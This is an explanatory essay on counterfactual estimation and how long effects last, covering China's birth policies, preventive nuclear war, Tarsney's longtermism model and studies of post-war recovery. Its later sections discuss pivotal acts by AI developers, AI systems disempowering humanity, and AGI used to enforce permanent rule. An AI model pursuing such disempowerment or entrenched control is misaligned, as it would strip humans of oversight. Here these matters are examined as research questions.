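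| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, policy of 1979 | Limits of the 1970s continue | Weighted blend, mostly South Korea and Thailand | No statistically significant effect |

Two quite different methods give similar estimates of the 1970s campaign's effect, 73 million and 85 million fewer people by about 1980. The dispute is over how many children Chinese couples would have had after that without the one-child limit. Goodkind argues that births were about to rebound, because women had postponed having children and the break-up of collective farms had made pregnancies harder to monitor. He assumes a rise to about four children per woman. He also cites the rush to marry after 1980, when the government relaxed its rules on late marriage. This argument is weak, because officials seem to have relaxed those rules in the belief that the one-child limit made them unnecessary. Without the limit, the rules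 would probably have stayed. Some rebound is plausible, but not a leap to 4.6 children per woman in one year. This suggests that the one-child policy by itself prevented many births but far fewer than 400 million, and I would not trust a more precise estimate.

The choice of baseline changes both the estimated effect of the one-child policy and the verdict on it. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. If continuing the earlier limits would have led to nearly the same population, this coercion achieved almost nothing, and the policy was worse than the alternative on practically any measure of value. If births would otherwise have rebounded strongly, the policy made the population much smaller, and whether that was an improvement depends on how one values total wellbeing, average wellbeing and people who do not yet exist.

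### The war that did not come

Other countries give some idea of what might have happened in the Chinese case, but there is no similar comparison for the early Cold War. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, and some prominent people argued that it should use this advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking soon. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the US Secretary of the Navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

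The case for attacking relied on the forecast that another world war was coming anyway and that both sides would have large arsenals by then. If so, a war fought early would kill fewer people. Suppose a preventive war would certainly kill 20 million people and a later nuclear war would kill 400 million. The early war saves lives on average only if it lowers the probability of the later one by more than 5 percentage points. If it lowers the probability from 100% to zero, it saves 380 million lives. If the probability starts at 10% and falls only to 6%, because a defeated country can rebuild and other states would hurry to get their own bombs, the early war kills 4 million more people on average than it saves.

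The larger war has not happened, but we cannot tell from one history how likely it was, so its absence does not show that the advocates of preventive war were wrong. The table shows how probable 76 years of peace between nuclear powers, from 1950 to 2026, would have been at various levels of risk. "Peace" here means only the absence of a large nuclear war, and the risk is assumed to be the same every year.

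| Chance of a large nuclear war each year | Probability of none in 76 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 3% | 10% |

Someone who began with equal confidence in a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 3% should now favour the lower figure by about nine to one. The odds favouring 0.1% over 1% are only two to one. The record is therefore good evidence against the claim that war was practically certain, which the simplest argument for attacking depended on, but it is weak evidence about whether the half-century was dangerous or fairly safe. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to write the history of a war that killed everyone.

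Historians can learn more from the occasions when war came close, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they must still estimate how likely the remaining steps to war were. Advocates of an immediate attack predicted that a Soviet arsenal would lead to war, and gave too little weight to the possibility that two arsenals would deter both governments from starting one. Even if the risk of a later war was high, the United States had other ways to reduce it, including alliances and arms control. Advocates had to show that attacking was better than these alternatives, which is harder than showing that it was better than drifting into a larger war.

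### Changes that would have come anyway

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on an action. Ord raises it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to speed up history permanently. If such a speed-up is possible, somebody will probably bring it about eventually. It is therefore probably wrong to value the action by the enormous difference between a world that gets the speed-up and a world that never does. When a change is overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it, acting now only brings it forward. The action is then worth no more than an advancement, whose value does not grow with the length of the future.

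Suppose a reform yields a benefit of 1 unit a year for 10,000 years. Compared with a world that never reforms, it is worth 10,000 units. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that someone else would have introduced it 30 years later. In that case the reformers deserve credit for only 30 units. The expected value is

0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 30 = 2,024 units.

Nearly all of this total comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would ever have made the reform. If the delay were 60 years instead of 30, the total would rise only to 2,048. If the chance that the reform would have come anyway were 90% instead of 80%, the total would fall to 1,027, and at 99% it would be about 130. A reform whose downsides total 3,000 units is worth making only if the chance that it would have come anyway is below about 70%. Probably no argument about what would have happened otherwise could convince people that this chance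 was 65% rather than 75%.

The example may even be too generous, because it treats the remaining 20% as a guarantee that the reform would never come, even though people have a long time to think of it. If there were instead a 1% chance each year that someone would introduce the reform, its expected value would be about 100 units.

Evidence about contingency usually comes from counting independent discoveries, such as the separate origins of farming. Ord mentions that the phonetic alphabet arose only once and may have been contingent. But a single origin is weaker evidence than it looks, because once neighbouring peoples can copy an alphabet, they have no reason to invent one, and we cannot tell whether they would have done so otherwise.

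An intervention that only brings a change forward can still have permanent effects. Goodkind's projections assume that fertility falls to 1.5 children per woman by 2060 in every scenario, so the birth rate ends up low either way. But he projects that China would have 1,165 million people in 2060 with its actual history and 2,110 million with the fertility of the 16 countries. The children who were not born in the 1970s and later decades had no children of their own, and a later fall in the birth rate elsewhere does not close the gap. A claim of inevitability should therefore specify the outcome, because an invention may be bound to come eventually even though the borders, languages or populations that result from its coming early are not.

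### Reactions that begin before the act

So far the intervention has had a clear starting date, but other people may respond to a plan long before anyone carries it out. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if no state ever prepares a surprise attack on its rivals. One state begins to prepare. Its rivals find out, hide their weapons programmes and stop cooperating on safety, and the future is now worth 70. Just before the attack, advisers estimate that going ahead would raise it to 85. They conclude that the attack makes the future 15 units better, but their baseline of 70 already includes the damage done by preparing. Compared with the original 100, the plan as a whole makes the future 15 units worse.

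Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a criticism of this kind in a 2022 essay on "pivotal acts", drastic steps, such as disabling other groups' hardware, that the first group to build a powerful AI might take to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critch argued that intending to carry one out does harm before the act itself, because it gives other developers reason to distrust the group and race against it. Whether that harm outweighs the protection is a matter of judgement, but an estimate that begins on the day of the act leaves the harm out.

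Anticipation of a plan can also help. Russell hoped that the threat of war would make war unnecessary, and if the Soviet government had given way, the plan would have done good without being carried out. Whether anticipation helps or harms, the baseline should branch off when other people first hear of the plan or start to suspect it.

Measurements made afterwards can also be distorted if the baseline includes some of the intervention's early effects. Gietel-Basten and colleagues date China's first policy from its official announcement in 1973, although they acknowledge that officials had been introducing it informally since 1971. By 1973, the blend of countries they compare with China already had higher fertility than China did. Goodkind argues that the late starting date makes their estimate of 85 million too low, because the policy had already prevented some births by then and the baseline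 reflects that.

### What would come after human extinction

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that even human extinction requires a forecast of what would follow, because another civilisation could replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop intelligence and build a civilisation, with hundreds of millions of years in which to do so. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%.

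If both chances are 50%, the probability that our region stays empty is 25%. If a replacement civilisation would also be as good, on average, as a human one, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it would be if the alternative were an empty universe. MacAskill gives this reduction as an example. If replacements would be only half as good, the reduction is 37.5%. If they would be more than a third better than humanity, preventing extinction would make the very long-run future worse.

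Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. We know of only one planet where a technological civilisation arose, and it took more than four billion years. But refusing to estimate the numbers amounts to assuming that the universe would stay empty, and there isn't good evidence for that either. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to AI systems that disempower or kill humanity. They would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks their takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one.

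The adjustment matters only on an impersonal view, and only to someone who counts value millions of years from now.

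## Estimating how long an effect will last

A reform that makes the world better by 1 unit a year is worth 50 units if it lasts 50 years and a million units if it lasts a million years. Few other assumptions can change an estimate so much, but there is very little evidence for any particular duration. Some philosophers think that nearly everything people do now will stop mattering within a few centuries. Others expect events in this century to settle much of what happens for as long as civilisation survives.

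### What it means for an effect to last

Persistence is how long an action keeps making a difference. The difference can end because somebody undoes the change, or because the same change would have happened by then anyway, as with the reform that others would have made thirty years later.

An effect washes out when it fades until the world is, in expectation, no better or worse for the action. This doesn't always happen, because societies can show path dependence, meaning that where they end up depends on earlier events. Countries still drive on the left or the right because of choices made generations ago.

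Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, but much less afterward, with far fewer possibilities having a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples. The paper doesn't define lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, because that would require specifying who is unable to change it. A dictator who could free his subjects but never will has locked in their condition as firmly as one who can't free them. One drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that the definition applies equally to a ruler who imposes his first idea forever and to a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

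An effect can last without being predictably good. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. The object will probably still be there in a million years, and would not have been otherwise, but it makes nobody better off. A more worrying possibility is that civilisation lasts while its quality drifts between good and terrible. Saving it would then have an enormous and permanent effect, but the expected value might be close to zero. Tarsney doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel out almost exactly, but he thinks it deserves investigation.

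An intervention can have a lasting expected effect even if the state it produces does not last. Suppose a society's moral standards rise or fall by one step each generation, with equal probability. If someone raises them by one step, their expected level in every later generation is one step higher than it would otherwise have been, even though the actual level will keep changing.

### Tarsney's model

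Tarsney considers interventions that try to move the world into a better state and keep it there. The value of such an intervention depends on how much better that state is, how much the intervention raises the probability of reaching it, how long the better state would last, and how long the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse one.

He captures both durations with a single number, r, the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference. Such an event might destroy the good state, or it might bring that state about in the world where nobody intervened. Either way, it no longer matters afterwards whether anybody did. If r is constant, the probability that no cancelling event has happened by year t is e^(−rt). An effect worth 1 unit a year then has a total expected value of

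∫ e^(−rt) dt (from 0 to ∞) = 1/r.

| Yearly rate r | Total value | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

If an effect is worth one unit a year and has a 1% chance of ending each year, its expected value is about 100 units and it has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the annual chance of ending is 0.01%, its expected value is about 10,000 units and it has a 90% chance of lasting that long. A reform would survive its first ten years 90% of the time at the higher rate and 99.9% of the time at the lower one, so a successful first decade is weak evidence that it will last 1,000 years.

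The rates of the two kinds of cancelling event add up. Suppose opponents have a 0.5% chance each year of repealing a reform, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody else would have introduced it. Then r is 1.5%, and the reform is worth 67 units. Making repeal impossible would lower r to only 1%, raising the value to 100.

Tarsney applies the model to a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 healthy years of life. Work on existential risk would make humanity slightly more likely to survive the next 1,000 years. He counts only the benefits of this work after that period. To estimate the increase in the chance of survival, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, could raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by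 p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the test hard.

In the steady-state version, people never settle other stars, and civilisation produces as much value as it does today, about 6 billion healthy years annually, for up to 500 million years. Multiplying this annual value by p gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years per year. To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, the difference must last about 83 million years on average, which requires r to be below 0.000000012 a year. That is extremely demanding, because the annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth and replaces humanity may alone exceed this limit.

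In the cubic-growth version, people begin to settle other stars 1,000 years from now. They spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. The expected value of the work on existential risk is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

where vₑ is the yearly value produced on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value produced around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by time t. That number grows roughly with the cube of time. Over a wide range, making r ten times smaller therefore makes the total about 10,000 times larger, because the difference lasts ten times as long and extends to about a thousand times as many stars.

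| Version | Work on existential risk is better if r is below | Average duration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| Steady state, with p = 10⁻¹⁰ and 100 times as much value each year | 0.006 a year | 170 years |
| Cubic growth | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |

The answer depends heavily on quantities other than r. In the second row, where p is less pessimistic and the future is richer, even a civilisation confined to one planetary system needs only modest stability. Tarsney declines to choose a value for r. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving the present century, which implies a risk of about 0.007 a year. Other estimates are generally at least 0.0001 a year. If the risk stayed at those levels for ever, the cubic-growth threshold would be hard to meet, but a civilisation that had already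 survived another thousand years might well be safer.

### When a small chance of permanence dominates

Someone who is unsure about r should not just use the most likely value. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that a reform's effects disappear at 1% a year and a 1% chance that they disappear at 0.01%. The expected total is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 199 units, and half of it comes from the unlikely case. The unlikely case accounts for even more of the expected effect at later dates. The chance that the effect lasts 1,000 years is about 0.9%, nearly all of it from the unlikely case.

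Tarsney uses the same reasoning on a much larger scale. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand, or to go below one in a thousand for the chance that, if settlement happens, the rate r is one in a million or lower. Those two chances make the work on existential risk at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. When he adds a one-in-a-million chance, given settlement, that computers around each star run 10²⁵ happy simulated lives, the ratio rises to about 158 billion. Nearly all of that depends on a combination of assumptions to which he gives a one-in-a-trillion probability, and the grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference.

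Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future holds for anyone willing to maximise expected value whatever the probabilities. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends entirely on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. He calls such choices "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, and leaves open whether people should accept them. The probabilities are also partly subjective. A reviewer of his paper suggested that the chance of the simulated lives might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make that scenario irrelevant. Tarsney found this overconfident but did not claim that the evidence ruled it out.

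Drastic interventions pose a different difficulty because p might be large. Consider a preventive war that kills 20 million people, leaving aside whether anyone may start it. At Tarsney's figure of 30 healthy years for each life, 600 million healthy years would be lost. If the war made humanity one percentage point more likely to survive the next thousand years, the expected gain in the steady-state version of his model would be 60 million healthy years in every year after that. The difference would have to last only ten years on average to offset the deaths. But if the war made survival one percentage point less likely, the expected future loss would be just as large, in addition to the years lost in the war. Advocates of such a war therefore don't need to rely on tiny probabilities or extreme persistence, but they must show that it makes survival more likely.

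### How effects might come to last much longer

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because new dangers may replace any that humanity overcomes. He notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today. He suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, because reforms are easier to undo, or to achieve later if they fail now.

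MacAskill disagrees with the common conclusion that preventing extinction is the only dependable way to improve the distant future. In his essay for Forethought on path dependence, he says an effect must meet three conditions to answer the washing-out objection. It must be path-dependent, so that history could easily have gone the other way, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must predictably change civilisation's expected value, even in the very distant future. He accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves wildly until it settles into one slot.

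Most of the mechanisms MacAskill describes depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives this AGI authority over the armed forces and police, which by now consist of other AI systems and robots, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. Whenever anyone doubts that the later systems still follow the constitution, the government restarts an original copy and has it check them. MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton in person what the US Constitution means.

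Copying makes the storage part of this scheme fairly easy. If each copy of a record has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be corrupted 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five only 0.001%. Keeping a learning system's values stable is harder, because it might reinterpret its goals as it meets new situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting difficult decisions to several freshly restarted copies and following the majority. An institution that cared only about stability could also forbid philosophical inquiry. They are confident that information could be preserved and that an institution that dominated the world could fend off threats, but less confident that AI systems could be given the intended values and keep them. They think it more likely than not that such a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. Their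 argument is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would do it.

MacAskill adds other ways people could gain lasting control. Rulers might stop dying of old age or leave digital copies of themselves. Governments and parents might choose the preferences of the next generation, and zealots might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. Existing arrangements might also face fewer disruptions. Inventors would eventually run out of disruptive technologies to discover, and a single world power would have no rivals. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking it, whoever claimed it first could keep it indefinitely.

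These mechanisms vary in strength. Longer lives may matter less than they seem to. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, raised the problem that several undying institutions with conflicting values might go on competing, and natural selection could continue among them. A world government or a permanent advantage for defenders would prevent this, but either would have to come about first.

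Temporary control could become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of success. After ten periods, or 10,230 years, the government has a 35% chance of still being in power. If it faced the same odds every ten years instead, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. If the periods doubled and the risk of failure also halved each time, its chance of never losing power would be about 81%. The argument therefore depends on whether each period in power makes the next one both longer and safer.

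The process might also work in favour of caution. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the country leading in AI might pause development for one month, and its leaders could use that month to decide whether to pause for another, and then perhaps several more. A short pause is easier to agree on than a ban lasting decades, and those who extend it will know more than those who began it. A commenter, Jacob Watts, pointed out that a government entrenching itself wants the same thing throughout, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about reflecting. Another commenter noted that opponents may resist even a one-month pause if they know its supporters hope to extend it.

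MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each is equally likely today. Variance falls by a third if events before 2100 shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in favour of either outcome. The estimate is his personal judgement of how much will be settled, and it doesn't cover whether anyone could steer events towards the better outcome.

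### Whether anyone can predict the direction

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can be justified in believing that an action available now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that if an action has even a small chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, these swamp every finite effect when we calculate the action's value. The same problem would undermine a calculation about next year if it included all later consequences, so the argument does not show that distant effects fade. His other two arguments bear more directly on drastic interventions.

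Schwitzgebel first argues that we cannot tell which actions have good effects over very long periods. To show how easily one can invent a story about long-run benefits, he supposes that a nuclear war today would have a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten the survivors into taking more care. For the next 10,000 years, their risk of extinction would be 1.9% a century instead of 2%. Even counting the risk from the war itself, humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He isn't recommending a war, and thinks we have no good way to assess such stories, including the more appealing ones about preventing extinction.

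The war in his example looks worthwhile only because its lesson is assumed to last so long. The survivors would have to remember it for about 5,000 years before their extra caution made up for the initial 5% risk. If they forgot it after 1,000 years, the chance of survival would fall to 12.7%. Nobody has evidence that a fright can make people more careful for 5,000 years, so we can reject this argument for war without knowing anything about the year one billion.

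Schwitzgebel also argues that even if an action were more likely to do good than harm, the chance of a good effect would become negligible as probabilities compounded over time. In an earlier blog post, to which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) is a reply, he argued similarly that humanity cannot survive for a million years if it faces a 1-in-100 risk of extinction every century. At that rate its chance would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But this holds only if the risk is known and never falls. If there is a 1% chance that humanity soon becomes almost perfectly safe, its chance of surviving a million years is close to 1%. Compounding is a strong objection to claims that a particular law or treaty will matter in a billion years, but a much weaker one to claims about effects over thousands of years. Tarsney leans towards planning for thousands or millions of years, not billions.

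In March 2025, before MacAskill's essay appeared, David Manheim argued in a post titled *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that people have a reasonable idea of what might cause extinction and of some ways to avoid it, but very little idea of how to improve a future in which humanity survives. He thinks most interventions would help in many plausible futures and do harm in many others, and that we don't know how likely each is. If an intervention is equally likely to do good or harm of the same size, its expected value is zero however long the effect lasts.

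Commenters replied to Manheim with examples such as the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage, whose supporters intended to improve the future. Those examples show that people can make large improvements on purpose, but not that the improvements will last for thousands of years. Other commenters suggested that AI systems with stable, well-understood goals could preserve improvements. Manheim answered that building such systems is the unsolved problem of AI alignment, and that most people would consider work on it closer to preventing existential risk. He has a point, but he overstates the contrast between preventing extinction and making lasting improvements. As another commenter observed, extinction from the causes he has in mind would also be unprecedented or nearly so, so there is little evidence about how to prevent it either.

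### How much depends on forecasts of AI

Most of MacAskill's mechanisms would be remote possibilities without AGI. In August 2025, when he wrote his essay for Forethought, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He thinks advanced AI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. In the Forethought summary, he estimates a greater than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast, will start within ten years.

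AGI alone would not lock anything in. If there is a 77% chance that AGI arrives by 2045, a 60% chance that explosive growth follows, and then a 60% chance that somebody uses the new technology to lock in important features of society, the chance of all three is about 28%. If the chances are instead 40%, 30% and 30%, the result is less than 4%. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and the second is hardly extreme.

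The date also matters for interventions unrelated to AI. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the values in their constitution survive until AGI and the institutions that follow preserve them. An ordinary political change could become permanent by lasting until a lock-in. If its effects disappear at a rate of 1% a year, a change made in 2026 has an 83% chance of surviving until 2045 and a 48% chance of surviving until 2100. At 5% a year, the chances are 39% and 2.5%. So even if MacAskill is right about AGI, the long-run value of a drastic intervention today depends partly on how quickly ordinary political and cultural changes fade.

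## What past upheavals show about lasting effects

Nobody can observe how quickly the effects of a future intervention will fade, but researchers have tracked the effects of some past upheavals for decades, and a few for more than a century. Bombed cities have regained their old size within twenty years. Some economists think a few years of foreign rule made parts of Germany more urban almost a century later, while others think it had no such effect.

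### Comparing places an upheaval hit with places it missed

To learn what an upheaval did, researchers compare the places it hit with similar places that escaped. Ideally, luck decided which ones escaped. On 9 August 1945, an American crew set out to drop an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Kokura, found it hidden by cloud, and bombed Nagasaki instead. The weather that morning had nothing to do with either city's economic prospects, so those prospects can't explain why Nagasaki was destroyed and Kokura was not.

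Luck rarely plays such a large part in determining which places go through an upheaval. Armies invade places that are rich, close or badly defended, and such places might have developed differently anyway. Economists therefore usually compare changes instead of levels. If towns that went through an upheaval grew by 30% and other towns grew by 20%, they estimate its effect at 10 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown equally without the upheaval. Researchers can check whether the two groups were growing at the same rate beforehand, but two groups can grow alike for fifty years and then diverge for an unrelated reason, such as the discovery of coal under one of them.

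The method also assumes that the upheaval did not affect the comparison group. Suppose that 10,000 people flee a bombed city and settle in the nearby city it is being compared with. The difference between the two populations changes by 20,000, although only 10,000 people moved.

### The French reforms in Germany

After 1792, the armies of revolutionary France, and later Napoleon's, occupied much of western and north-western Germany. The French abolished guilds, which had controlled who could practise a trade, weakened the landlords' feudal rights, and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, used this episode to test whether radical reforms imposed by foreigners can make a place more prosperous in the long run. They argue that the French chose territory for defensive and ideological reasons,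 not for its industrial potential, which hardly anyone could have foreseen.

"The Consequences of Radical Reform: The French Revolution" compares 19 German territories, eight of which were under French rule for 3 to 19 years. Its main comparison leaves out the six territories east of the Elbe, where landlords had been much more powerful. Since there are no good income figures for the period, it measures prosperity by urbanisation, the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants.

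| Year | French-ruled territories | Other territories west of the Elbe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

Between 1800 and 1900, the French-ruled territories gained 4.7 percentage points on the others. Between 1750 and 1900, they gained about 7.5 points, but much of that gain came before 1800, when the reforms had barely begun. In a fuller analysis that accounts for the length of French rule, a territory ruled for 19 years has a 12-point advantage in 1900.

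There was no sign of a benefit in 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that open markets and equal laws mattered most once industrial technology reached Germany, mainly after that date. If they are right, an effect can stay invisible for half a century and then grow, and anyone who assessed the reforms in 1850 would have called them a failure. But something else could also have caused the difference during those fifty years.

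To connect urbanisation with the reforms themselves, they built an index of the average number of years that four reforms had been in force. These were the civil code, the end of serfdom, the reform of landholding and the abolition of guilds. In Brunswick, the old dynasty returned after Napoleon's fall and undid much of what the French had done. By 1850 the four reforms had been in force there for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years, which gives an index of 16. The Rhineland's index was about 50, because a new elite there had done well out of the French laws and fought to keep them after the French left.

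Rulers who expected their economies to grow may have reformed earlier, so a simple correlation between the index and urbanisation could be misleading. To address this, the researchers predicted each territory's index from the length of French rule and related only the predicted part to urbanisation. Each additional year on the index was associated with about 0.29 points more urbanisation. By 1900, the French-ruled territories were 18 years ahead of the others west of the Elbe on the index, which would account for about 5 points of urbanisation.

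The statistical support is uneven. If French rule had had no effect, the chance of seeing differences this large after 1800 would be about 5% when territories are weighted by population and 46% when they are weighted equally. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the positive effects are significant only in some versions of the analysis, and are more confident that the reforms did no economic harm.

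Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) argue in *The French revolution and German industrialization* that the index is wrong. They removed serfdom from it, because serfdom had nearly disappeared from the region before the French came, and changed 31 of the 57 remaining dates.

| Average index in 1850 | Acemoglu and colleagues | Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| French-ruled territories | 32.4 years | 32.8 years |
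| Others west of the Elbe | 16.3 years | 28.5 years |
| Others east of the Elbe | 25.1 years | 32.0 years |

With the new dates, the lead over the other western territories shrinks from 16 years to about 4. If each year still added 0.29 points to urbanisation, the reforms would explain little more than 1 point. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a reform. For southern Bavaria, Acemoglu and colleagues date the civil code to 1900, when all of Germany adopted one. Kopsidis and Bromley date the equivalent change to 1818, because they count any law or constitution that had the same effect. Their rule seems better for the economic question, although it requires more judgement about what each law achieved in practice.

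Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that short occupations could have changed much. Five of the eight territories were under French rule for six years and Hanover for three, and several of these later suspended the reforms. Even with the original dates, the index grew more slowly in these six territories than in places that the French never ruled, so the apparent link between occupation and reform depends on the Rhineland and the Palatinate. But Kopsidis and Bromley overstate this point when they say that only 5% of the population lived under the French for more than six years, since the populations in their table give 14%.

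Kopsidis and Bromley's alternative explanation is coal. By 1900, Germany had three major coal-producing territories, and the French had ruled two of them, the Rhineland and Mark, which contained the Ruhr coalfield. Acemoglu and colleagues had checked that their result held without Mark, but they did not exclude the Rhineland. Coal was certainly important, but Kopsidis and Bromley's model does not rule out a contribution from the reforms. It explains urbanisation by the amount of coal mined and the shares of people working in farming and industry. If the reforms helped people open factories, they would have changed those shares, and their effect on urbanisation would appear in the model as an effect of industry.

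Acemoglu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, revisited the dispute with more detailed data on 447 counties in what later became Prussia. Edwards points out that places with similar urbanisation in 1800 were not necessarily equally developed, because much of the industry was in villages. Around that year, about a quarter of the population lived in towns in both western and eastern Prussia. But 9.7% of people in the west worked in manufacturing, compared with 3.6% in the east, and an entrepreneur had opened a mechanised spinning mill near the Rhine in 1784. French rule was concentrated in the west. After allowing for how far east each county lay and for other regional differences, Edwards found no beneficial effect of French rule on wages, tax revenue or the other outcomes he examined.

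This is strong but not decisive evidence against the reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues had also allowed for longitude, which made their estimated effect larger and more precise. Edwards also uses a different baseline. The Prussian government freed trades from guild control in 1810, so a comparison within Prussia mostly measures what French reforms added to Prussian ones that came soon afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues included southern states where, by their dating, guilds lasted until the 1860s. I think there is decent evidence that the reforms did not leave these places poorer, but only weak evidence that they made them richer.

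### Cities and districts that recovered from bombing

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether the cities that suffered most stayed smaller. They followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombing had hardly touched about 80% of them. They used the deaths and destroyed buildings in each city to estimate how much of its change in size between 1940 and 1947 was due to the bombing, then looked at whether the city grew faster or slower afterwards.

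If the damage had been permanent, a city's wartime loss would not have affected its later growth, and the coefficient linking the two would have been 0. Complete recovery would have given a coefficient of −1. The estimate for growth up to 1960 was −1.05. After allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war, it was −0.76, meaning that cities had made up about three-quarters of their losses. By 1965 it was −1.03. The margin of error on that last figure runs from about 70% recovery to a substantial overshoot, which clearly rules out permanent damage on the scale of the original loss.

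Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth paths, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer. By Davis and Weinstein's figures, the bomb immediately killed a fifth of Hiroshima's population, so the city could not have recovered just because its old residents came home. Government money explains little of the recovery either, since most regional aid went to rural areas. In a later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that bombed cities typically regained their share of manufacturing as well.

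Their explanation is that each city had a natural place in the economy because of its harbour, river or plain, which fire does not destroy. This cannot be the whole explanation. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was the city's main business district again within five years, and that observable natural advantages did not explain this. Perhaps people rebuilt there because they expected everyone else to do so. If so, the survival of that shared expectation mattered as much as that of the harbour, and an upheaval that destroys such expectations could have longer-lasting effects than bombing.

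Vietnam is a harder test because it was much poorer and the bombing was the most intense in military history. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared districts that received different amounts of bombing. The American air force may have chosen districts that were already unusual, so they used the differences in bombing that came from distance to the 17th parallel, the line that divided North and South Vietnam. Districts close to the line were bombed more heavily because of where diplomats had drawn it, not because of their economic prospects. Across 584 districts, they found no robust negative effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density up to 2002, about thirty years after the heaviest bombing.

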